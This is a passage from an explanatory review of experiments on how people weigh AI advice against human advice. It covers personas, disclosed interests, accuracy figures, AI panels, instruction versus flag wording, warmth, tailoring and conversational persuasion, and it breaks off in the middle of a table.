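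Another possible explanation is that teachers interpreted the same error differently depending on whether a colleague or an algorithm made it. A colleague who gives 5 out of 10 for four correct answers out of five has probably made a mistake, but an algorithm might be applying a marking rule that the teacher doesn't know about. The ratings partly fit this explanation, because teachers' opinion of the colleague depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient, while their opinion of the algorithm did not, as if they saw it as following fixed rules. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

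The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't suggest that familiarity with technology helps people catch an AI's errors. But the teachers had no personal stake in the mark, unlike a founder reading a score for their own plan.

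### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared ChatGPT with fellow students and experts. Students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles and estimated what percentage of each a person, rather than AI, had written. They then saw an estimate from another source and could revise their own. Fu and Hanaki have since extended the paper with newer experiments.

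In the main experiment, with 87 students, the average weight of advice was 0.592 for ChatGPT and 0.326 for other students. The two sources were almost equally accurate, each off by about 28 percentage points on average. There was therefore little reason to give ChatGPT's advice so much more weight, although the students had no way of knowing how accurate either source was.

In 2025, Fu and Hanaki repeated the experiment with new groups and added advice from 11 university linguists. Participants gave the linguists' advice an average weight of 0.551, compared with 0.505 for ChatGPT's and 0.322 for advice from students in the earlier sessions. The linguists' estimates were off by about 31 points, slightly worse than those of the other two sources. Participants did not know that the linguists, unlike the student advisers, had not been paid for accuracy.

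These results suggest that people gave the linguists extra weight because of their profession. But the advice came from real sources and was not identical under different labels, so differences in the estimates may have contributed. People also gave ChatGPT less weight in 2025 than in the main experiment in 2023 and 2024. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text had changed. If so, any ranking of AI against experts may soon be out of date.

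### Expert personas

An AI system told to play a "senior investment analyst" gains an expert's title and may also start to write like one. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested titles and writing styles separately. They wrote advice on eight financial situations in the neutral, analytical style of an AI, the structured style of a financial planner, and the informal style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same. Each of 285 American adults read advice on four situations, with correct labels, false labels or no labels.

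Without labels, readers rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. Correct labels added little. False labels mainly helped the AI-style text. When its label named an expert, readers rated its quality and its fit to the situation 0.47 standard deviations higher than when it had no label. These last comparisons were exploratory, and Kapadia and colleagues report no similar gain in trust or willingness to follow the advice.

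A persona's writing style may therefore matter more than its title. But the planner's style differed from the AI's in tone, structure and way of reasoning, so the experiment cannot show which of these impressed readers. It also measured ratings of short texts about other people's finances, not decisions. An expert title does not always persuade people either. In the flood-defence experiment, some people abandoned the experts' recommendation after an AI assistant argued against it.

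### A chatbot with a disclosed interest

A link to an institution can affect both perceived expertise and trustworthiness, because a bank may seem knowledgeable about investments but also self-interested. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with a choice between two funds that tracked the same index. Investors first decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each of six periods, then chose a fund. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

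One fund was always better for a given investor, whatever the index did. If someone invested 50 units per period, the amount left from each payment after both fees, before any change in the index, was

$$A: (50-2)\times 0.91 = 43.68 \qquad B: (50-6)\times 0.97 = 42.68$$

so A was better. For someone who invested 100, the figures were 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B. The two funds would break even at about 67 units.

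The researchers instructed a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. They presented it either as a neutral AI adviser or as an adviser from the investor's bank. In the bank version, investors learned that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Other investors chatted with human advisers, knowing that these advisers earned a commission. The table shows the share who chose the better fund.

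| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without special expertise | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without any advice, 63.7 per cent of people chose the better fund. The bank's chatbot influenced choices about as much as the neutral one, whether it steered people towards the better fund or the worse one. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the bank version's effect towards the worse fund could have been up to about 9 percentage points smaller, but the neutral chatbot's total effect in that direction was 29 points.

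This doesn't show that people ignore conflicts of interest, because investors did not know which fund triggered the bonus and so could not tell which recommendation to distrust. The bank's name may also have made the source seem more expert while the bonus made it seem less trustworthy, so that the two effects cancelled out. Greubel and colleagues also ran the versions on different days instead of randomly assigning people to them, though adjusting for participants' characteristics changed the results little.

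The chatbots also gave reasons, mentioning the funds' fees in about 91 per cent of their conversations, so investors may have been responding to the arguments and paying little attention to who made them. Human advisers mentioned fees in about 81 per cent of conversations. Professional advisers were better than the other humans at promoting the worse fund, but only 200 investors spoke to professionals, so their figures are less certain.

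Other evidence on disclosure is mixed. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, but simply labelling it as AI did not. People may need to know what a system is trying to do before they can discount its advice.

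### Published accuracy

Accuracy figures give people a more direct reason to trust or doubt an AI. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment, people generally relied more on the AI when they saw a high accuracy figure. Low figures can make people more cautious.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues gave 545 Americans transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned its accuracy before deciding.

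Participants switched to the AI's guess on 24 per cent of the transcripts when they did not know its accuracy, and on 18 per cent when they did. Knowing the accuracy reduced their reliance on the two weaker AIs but made no clear difference to their reliance on the one that was 60 per cent accurate. The AI that was 20 per cent accurate lowered participants' accuracy below what they had achieved alone, but only when they did not know how accurate it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the overreliance to participants having expected the weak AIs to be better than they were.

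The figures in this experiment applied to the exact guesses participants were considering, but a published accuracy figure usually comes from other material. A company's claim that its system is 90 per cent accurate may be based on questions with known answers, in which case the founder learns little from it about how well the system judges demand for a new product.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied a similar problem in a simulated market. Participants could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score that represented how well it would generalise. Showing only the accuracy score helped participants avoid poor systems, but the benefit shrank when poor systems were common. Showing this score did not change how often participants delegated overall.

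Even with full information, people used AI less than they should have. Participants who could see both scores avoided poor systems but delegated only about 58 per cent of predictions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. They lost about 20 per cent compared with delegating everything.

People can also judge accuracy from experience. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) reports an experiment on spotting computer-generated faces. People agreed more with a 90 per cent accurate AI than with a 60 per cent accurate one, even when the researchers falsely told them that the better AI was 60 per cent accurate. They may have noticed that it was more accurate, but people who answer correctly on their own will also agree more often with a better AI by coincidence.

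*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made language-model advisers more persuasive but did not do the same for human advisers. A founder who has had several good answers from a chatbot may therefore give more weight to its opinion of their business plan, even if those answers were about other topics.

### Agreement among several AIs

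A founder who doubts one AI's verdict might ask two more. If each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, each one that agrees multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 7/3, and each one that disagrees divides them by the same amount. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\frac{(7/3)^m}{1+(7/3)^m}$$

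where $m$ is the size of the majority minus the size of the minority. Three advisers who all agree are right about 93 per cent of the time, and five who all agree are right about 99 per cent of the time. A three-to-two split is worth no more than one adviser, at 70 per cent.

However, AI systems rarely make independent errors. A model asked three times under three names mostly repeats its mistakes, as Sunkavalli's essay scores showed, and different models may share training data. Agreement among AI answers is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies.

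In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of one, three or five AIs on crowd workers in Japan. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases and gave a written explanation. Participants' decisions were more accurate with three AIs than with one on incomes (73.7 per cent against 70.6) and dating (a median of 68 per cent against 64), but not detectably so on reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

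People followed unanimous AI panels much more often than divided ones. With three AIs, participants who disagreed with the majority about someone's income switched 84 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44 per cent if it was split. Participants who started with the right answer when the majority was wrong kept it 21 per cent of the time against a unanimous panel and 60 per cent against a split one. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

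Some of this deference was sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they agreed. Agreement also depended on the case rather than random assignment, so unanimous and divided panels advised on different people.

On two of the three tasks, people deferred less when one of the five AIs disagreed with the rest than when all five agreed. Switching fell from 67 to 38 per cent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 per cent on the dating task. But people did not become detectably better at keeping a correct first answer, so the dissenter may have made them more cautious about good advice as well as bad. When the panel split three to two, consulting it did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

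Tsuchiya and Baba also gave three-AI panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, and recruited 88 more people to use them. A separate check confirmed that people saw these advisers as more human-like, but reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly on any task. Switch rates with the human-like and standard panels were 63 and 64 per cent on incomes, 41 and 40 per cent on reoffending, and 52 and 45 per cent on dating. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference of ten points. Faces and first names also don't suggest expertise, so a panel of "senior investment analysts" might have a different effect.

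## Wording a finding as an instruction, a flag or a question

If an AI system finds no evidence in a business plan that anyone would buy the product, it could tell the founder "Do not launch yet", flag the plan with "No evidence of demand", or ask "Which part of the plan shows that people will pay for this?" The finding is the same each time, but only the instruction tells the founder what to do about it.

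### The framing effect

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording the same information differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first programme.

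Attribute framing is a simpler version that describes a single feature in positive or negative terms. Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that people rated minced beef more favourably when the label read "75% lean" than when it read "25% fat", though the difference shrank once they had tasted it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite a medical example in which people thought a treatment was more effective when it was described as having a "50% success rate" than when it was described as having a "50% failure rate".

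In a pure framing effect, the two wordings carry the same information, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. The beef labels meet this condition, but many studies of how to "frame" AI do not. In Guidi, Reina and colleagues' *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (2025), 280 Italians read a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu, and then rated various uses of AI. The texts had little effect on trust, but they also gave readers different information. Manne's *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (2025) describes research in which users forgave an AI's small mistakes more readily if they had heard that it was competent. That claim is also new information and, if true, a good reason to overlook a small mistake.

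Instructions fail the test too. "Call the police" carries more information than "risk of violence", because it implies that the risk is high enough to justify calling them. How high that is depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Let $c$ be the harm of sending police to someone who would not have been violent, and $d$ the harm of sending only medics to someone who would. Calling the police is then the better choice when the probability of violence $p$ satisfies

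$$p > \frac{c}{c+d}$$

If an unnecessary police visit does three times as much harm as failing to call the police when they are needed, calling them is justified only when the chance of violence is above 75 per cent. For a man with a 30 per cent chance of becoming violent, a flag would be accurate but an instruction to call the police would be wrong. Telling a founder "Do not launch yet" similarly assumes something about how much the founder can afford to lose.

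### "80% correct" and "20% wrong"

Accuracy figures allow a clean test of wording, because "right 80 per cent of the time" and "wrong 20 per cent of the time" mean the same thing. Earlier results conflict. As Vicente and Matute recount, Lacson and colleagues found that the choice between these wordings affected how people used an automated aid for spotting a letter among other letters. Kim and Song found no difference between the wordings when people chose equipment for surviving in a desert, but giving either figure made people trust the AI less than giving no figure.

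Vicente and Matute ran their own test with 175 students, who classified images of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten of them, all with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. On those ten, students erred 13 per cent of the time if they had read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20 per cent of the time if they had read that 80 per cent were correct, and 29 per cent of the time if they had read neither statement.

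According to the paper's abstract, emphasising errors protected people more than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The published averages and spreads imply a gap of 7 percentage points in favour of "20% wrong", with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 in favour of "20% wrong". The only significant difference between groups was between "20% wrong" and no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The experiment therefore supports telling people the error rate, but it doesn't show that this works better than telling them the accuracy rate.

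The students' own estimates also count against a simple framing effect. Those who had read "80% correct" later guessed that the AI had been wrong 35 per cent of the time, while those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27 per cent. The positive wording should have made the AI seem more reliable, not less. (The true figure was 16.7 per cent, which the researchers had rounded.)

### Emergency calls and a biased model

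The main experiment on instructions and flags is Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues' *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 lay people, who each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental-health emergency. For each call, participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent.

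The researchers randomly varied, between participants, whether a summary of the same emergency described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. This design works without an agreed right answer, because if people call the police more often for the African-American version of the same case, they are treating race as a reason to call.

One group of 102 clinicians and 108 lay people decided without AI. The others saw output from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had trained one version on about 2,000 short sentences to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and they used an unbiased version for comparison. Some participants saw the output as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model suggested the police,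 and no flag when it suggested medical help. The biased instructions went to 90 clinicians and 103 lay people, and the biased flags went to 79 clinicians and 97 lay people.

The table shows how a man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If people called the police for 40 per cent of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called them for about 51 per cent of African-American men.

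| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American v white | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim v religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Lay people, African-American v white | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Lay people, Muslim v religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

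Neither clinicians nor lay people showed a clear bias without AI. When biased AI advice was worded as an instruction, both groups became more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, and clinical experience did not clearly reduce the effect. When the biased advice was worded as a flag, the disparities were no longer detectable.

Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, so a significant result for instructions and a non-significant one for flags do not prove that the two differed. A direct comparison of the published estimates shows a clear gap between instructions and flags for religion, but the gap for race could be due to chance. The finding that people were unbiased to begin with is also tentative because the summaries stated race outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or an accent might have brought out prejudices that an explicit description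 did not.

### Ignoring good flags as well as bad ones

Ignoring a bad model's flags protects people from its errors, but they may ignore a good model's flags too. The next table shows how much the odds of calling the police rose when the AI's output pointed towards calling them.

| Participants and model | Instructions | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
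| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Lay people, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Lay people, biased model | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

Lay people followed the unbiased model's instructions, but there is no clear sign that its flags influenced them. Showing them nothing might have protected them from the biased model just as well as showing them flags. The clinicians did better because they followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model pointed to the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. But the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is borderline, so there is only weak evidence that flags helped clinicians tell a good model from a bad one.

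The earlier formula for final accuracy shows when this trade is worth making. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The formula then reduces to

$$\text{final accuracy} = 0.70 + 0.21\,(H - F)$$

where $H$ and $F$ are again the rates at which the person accepts good and bad advice. Changing an instruction to a flag helps only if it lowers $F$ by more than $H$. If it lowers both equally, accuracy stays the same, and if the AI is more accurate than the person, accuracy falls.

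The hotline experiment can't supply these rates, because its cases had no correct answers. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used cases with correct answers. Under time pressure, 35 trauma specialists and trainees decided whether patients in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases, a display summarised the findings about the patient. In others, it also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end. The recommendations were right 75 per cent of the time.

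Compared with no AI, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendation (interval 1.21 to 2.70) and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding a recommendation is better than giving the summary alone. It also provides no evidence that leaving out the recommendation improves decisions, at least when the AI is usually right.

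The participants did not follow the recommendations blindly either. They switched answers in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation appeared after they had chosen a wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation appeared after they had chosen a right one. These numbers are small, and in about a third of all decisions participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared, so it could not have affected those answers.

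Researchers have done little to replicate the hotline result. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians published up to May 2025. Only one compared prescriptive with descriptive advice, and it appears to be the hotline experiment. Another found that assertive advice improved some of the clinicians' attitudes towards the AI, which is a different outcome from following its advice.

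### Whose decision it is

Another argument for flags does not depend on accuracy. The philosopher Jannik Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that a decision belongs to a person when it reflects that person's own value judgements. He imagines a recruiter who follows an AI's ranking of candidates without knowing how it weighs experience against diversity. The choice is less her own, even if the AI's facts are all correct. A description leaves more of the decision to the person. A doctor who learns that a mole is "potentially cancerous" can remove it, monitor it or leave it alone, depending on what matters to the patient.

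Zeiser adds that descriptions also involve value judgements, because designers decide what to measure and which data to use. A flag for risk of violence is a clear example. Somebody has to choose how much risk triggers it, and that choice may conceal the same weighing of harms that an instruction requires. Reporting the estimated probability would expose more of the judgement, though people may still misread the number.

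### Explanations as questions

A question leaves even more of the reasoning to the user. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Some received no help, some an AI's explanation of why a statement was valid or not, and some the relevant information as a question. For the business plan, an explanation might be "The survey does not establish demand, because people who like a product may not pay for it", and the question would be "If people like a product, does it follow that they will pay for it?"

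People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who saw explanations or had no help. MIT Media Lab's project description, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that questions also made people keener to check other sources.

The AI in this experiment was always right, so anyone who always accepted its verdict would have made no mistakes. The people who saw explanations must therefore have rejected some sound advice. Questions may have reduced this underreliance by leading people to a conclusion they would have resisted if the AI had stated it. The experiment cannot show whether questions help people catch an AI's mistakes, and a leading question from a mistaken AI might mislead people as effectively as a stated verdict. The gain was also in spotting flawed statements, which people could achieve by becoming more suspicious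 of every statement, but they would then reject more valid ones too.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 participants 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered first alone, then with a suggestion from an AI that was wrong in about 22 per cent of decisions, and then with one of six additions. The 18 people whose addition was a set of AI-generated questions did not become significantly more accurate (p = 0.302). Chen and colleagues suspect that the questions took too much effort and reduced trust. However, a study of 18 people could easily miss a real benefit, and these participants saw the questions after the AI's answer, not in place of it.

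The content of a prompt may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. Those who received "Assumptions" prompts were the most accurate at judging whether there were errors, while those who received "WhatIf" prompts did worse than people with no prompts. The advantage of the "Assumptions" prompts was not uniform after adjustment for differences between participants.

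These prompts are all meant to make people think about an answer the AI has already reached. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes them from clarifying questions, which ask what the user wants before the AI answers. A clarifying question could make an instruction more defensible. If the system first asks how much money the founder can afford to lose, it no longer has to guess the threshold for saying "Do not launch yet".

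## Conversational tone, tailoring and dialogue

A "conversational" judgement can have three separate features. Tone covers greetings, praise and emojis. Tailoring connects the judgement to what the system knows about the user. Dialogue lets the user ask questions and raise objections. The chat version of the founder's verdict would have all three if it opened with praise, compared the business to the café the founder used to run, and replied when the founder objected that friends had promised to buy the product. Researchers can test each feature without the others. For example, they can make a fixed message warm or tailored, or let users question a system whose replies are cold and impersonal.

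### Tone and tailoring in the flood-budget experiment

Yazan and colleagues varied tone and tailoring in their experiment on a flood-defence budget. Participants gave their job or field of study and their hobbies, then read about an invented city considering automatic flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they gave their decision and confidence rating again.

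The neutral assistant answered each question in a sentence, added three bullet points, and encouraged the participant to reconsider the budget. The warm version also praised the question and used emojis. The tailored version said it would explain the answer in terms of the participant's background, then used analogies and vocabulary from that background. All versions used the same counterarguments, and each combination had 100 to 103 participants.

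| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% (44 of 78) |

The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, warmth alone reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points (95 per cent interval 1.1 to 14.3) and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6 (1.0 to 14.2). The assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the one with neither, as the 3.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The intervals for the single features come close to zero, so their true effects could be much smaller.

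### Less persuasion, similar decisions

The differences in persuasion did not carry over to reliance. Across all four versions, 57 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, with no detectable difference between versions. The warm, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts by only 4.0 points, but nearly as many people reversed their decision after talking to it as after talking to the neutral, untailored one. Average confidence in the experts was still between 55 and 63 after the conversation, so some participants probably rejected the budget while thinking fairly well of the experts who had recommended it. That would be consistent if they accepted that the risks were real but preferred to spend the money on other services.

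However, the experiment measured decisions much less precisely than confidence. On the published counts, the interval for the 6-point gap in reversals between the two neutral assistants runs from 10 points in the opposite direction to 22 points in the same direction. The experiment could therefore have missed a sizeable effect of tone or tailoring on decisions. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that a change of a few points in confidence may be too small to change a yes-or-no decision, and that people may have cared little about a fictional budget.

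Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their decision just because they were asked again. Only 9.5 per cent of those who first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests the assistant caused many of the reversals. But the assistant also kept encouraging people to reconsider, and some may have taken this as a hint about what the researchers wanted.

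### Why the plain version may have persuaded most

Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations but tested none of them. Accuracy matters in a decision about flood risk, and the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent. Praise and personal references might have looked like attempts to persuade. Earlier research also found that emoticons make people seem less competent in formal settings. Tailoring made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, and the extra words may have diluted the arguments.

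Dilution cannot explain the whole pattern, because tailoring lengthened the warm answers by the same amount without making them less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's hobbies suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place coming from a neutral one. They did not ask participants how natural or manipulative the answers seemed, which would have helped to test this explanation.

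The participants' trust ratings do little to settle the question. "Competent trust" was highest for the plain assistant, at 5.09 out of 7 compared with 4.79 to 4.87 for the others, but the differences were not significant. The scale also included items on whether the assistant was unbiased and honest and had integrity, so it didn't directly measure competence.

Participants rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 out of 7, compared with 5.41 for the warm one. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding praise and emojis to an assistant that was already fairly friendly. A brusque assistant might have done worse than either.

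### Warmth when the answer is wrong

Warmth did affect reliance in an experiment with right and wrong answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A warm or neutral chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

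People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Some participants always checked and others never did. The researchers think uncertainty probably explains the effect of warmth on agreement. Someone who has no idea which country has the most forest may be more easily swayed by a friendly manner than someone who already has an opinion.

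The effect of a chatbot's tone may also depend on the stakes. In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su had 227 Americans read a conversation in which a chatbot advised someone about online security or wearing a mask. The chatbot gave the same advice in either a supportive or a precise style. Supportive wording increased people's sense that the chatbot cared, but this sense predicted following the advice only in the low-risk scenarios. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the best predictor overall. These are correlations, so they don't show that either one caused people to follow the advice.

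Other human-like features, such as the faces and names on Tsuchiya and Baba's AI panels, have had little detectable effect on reliance. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a system that matched the user's personality made a better impression but was no more persuasive, while a dominant system was more persuasive but less liked.

### Tailoring the manner or the argument

Rahman and colleagues separated two kinds of tailoring in their stock-ranking experiment. Style tailoring matched the AI's manner to the participant's personality, so a strong extravert got exclamation marks and emojis. Context tailoring connected the arguments to facts such as the participant's job, income, household and values. For example, the AI might tell someone who valued security that a stable company suited their priorities.

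Context tailoring produced the rise in changed rankings described earlier and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Style tailoring was associated with a rise in changed rankings about half as large, from 40.8 to 53.3 per cent, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The style changes were also harder to notice. They raised participants' ratings of how well the AI matched their way of communicating by about half a point out of 7, while context tailoring raised ratings of how well it used their circumstances by more than two points. A more noticeable change of style might have had a larger effect.

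Context tailoring changed the order in which people ranked the stocks, but had no detectable effect on how willing they were to invest in them. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each stock. During the conversation, the gap between their ratings for the AI's first and last choices moved about 27 points in the AI's favour, with or without context tailoring.

People who received context tailoring noticed its influence, rating the AI's effect on their decision at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 without tailoring, but they still moved towards the AI's ranking. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's also moved more, even though they thought its advice was less correct. They moved more partly because someone who already agrees with the AI has no room to move closer.

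The tailoring in this experiment may have worked better than in the flood-budget one because it was relevant to the decision. Someone's income and attitude to risk are good reasons to prefer one stock to another, but their hobby has no bearing on the cost of a flood. Another difference is that Rahman and colleagues' AI had each participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, whereas the flood assistant had no information about what participants had decided.

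Tailored advice can mislead even when the personal details are relevant. Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI's ranking in advance, without considering the participant, so the AI could have used the same person's values to argue for any of the six possible orders. A founder who gets tailored advice should therefore ask whether a personal detail supports the conclusion. Having only six months' savings is a reason to delay a risky launch, but it is not evidence about whether customers want the product.

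Tailoring has added little in political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults who talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, but giving the models information about people's views, and in some versions their demographics, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64).

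### Conversation and fixed messages

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested conversations against 200-word messages written by the same models. Conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more with GPT-4.5. They shifted opinion by roughly 10 points, compared with roughly 7 for the messages. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later.

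Some of this advantage may have come from the amount of material. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which let the AI say far more than it could in a 200-word message. To isolate the effect of taking part, researchers could show the transcript of each conversation to someone else and compare how far the two people's opinions moved. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found a short written message about as persuasive as a conversation with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' study was much larger than earlier ones that found no difference, so it is stronger evidence that conversations of this length persuade more.

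Facts seem to account for much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the strategy the models used. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that rely more on personal connection or shared values did worse than the simple instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences. The other was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values.

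Across all the versions tested, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion. This is a correlation, and instructing an AI to use more facts could also change the tone or structure of its replies. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that people who made more checkable claims were also more persuasive, so the pattern is not limited to AI.

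Responses with more claims also tended to contain more false ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. The errors do not seem to have made the arguments more persuasive, since telling another model to invent information did not detectably increase persuasion. A founder may therefore be convinced by the number of claims a chat makes about the market, even though some are false and there are too many to check.

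### Asking the AI to explain its advice

Most of the issues in the political experiments had no correct answer, so those experiments could not show whether dialogue helps people recognise bad advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used a task with correct answers. They asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time.

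One group saw only the prediction. Another could explore explanations on a dashboard, such as which facts about the applicant had mattered most. Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through chat. Two of these chats offered menus of questions, and one of them also drew attention to the facts the participant had relied on. The third used GPT-4 and let people type whatever they wanted. The table covers cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed.

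| Explanation | Switched to the AI when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | Average time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
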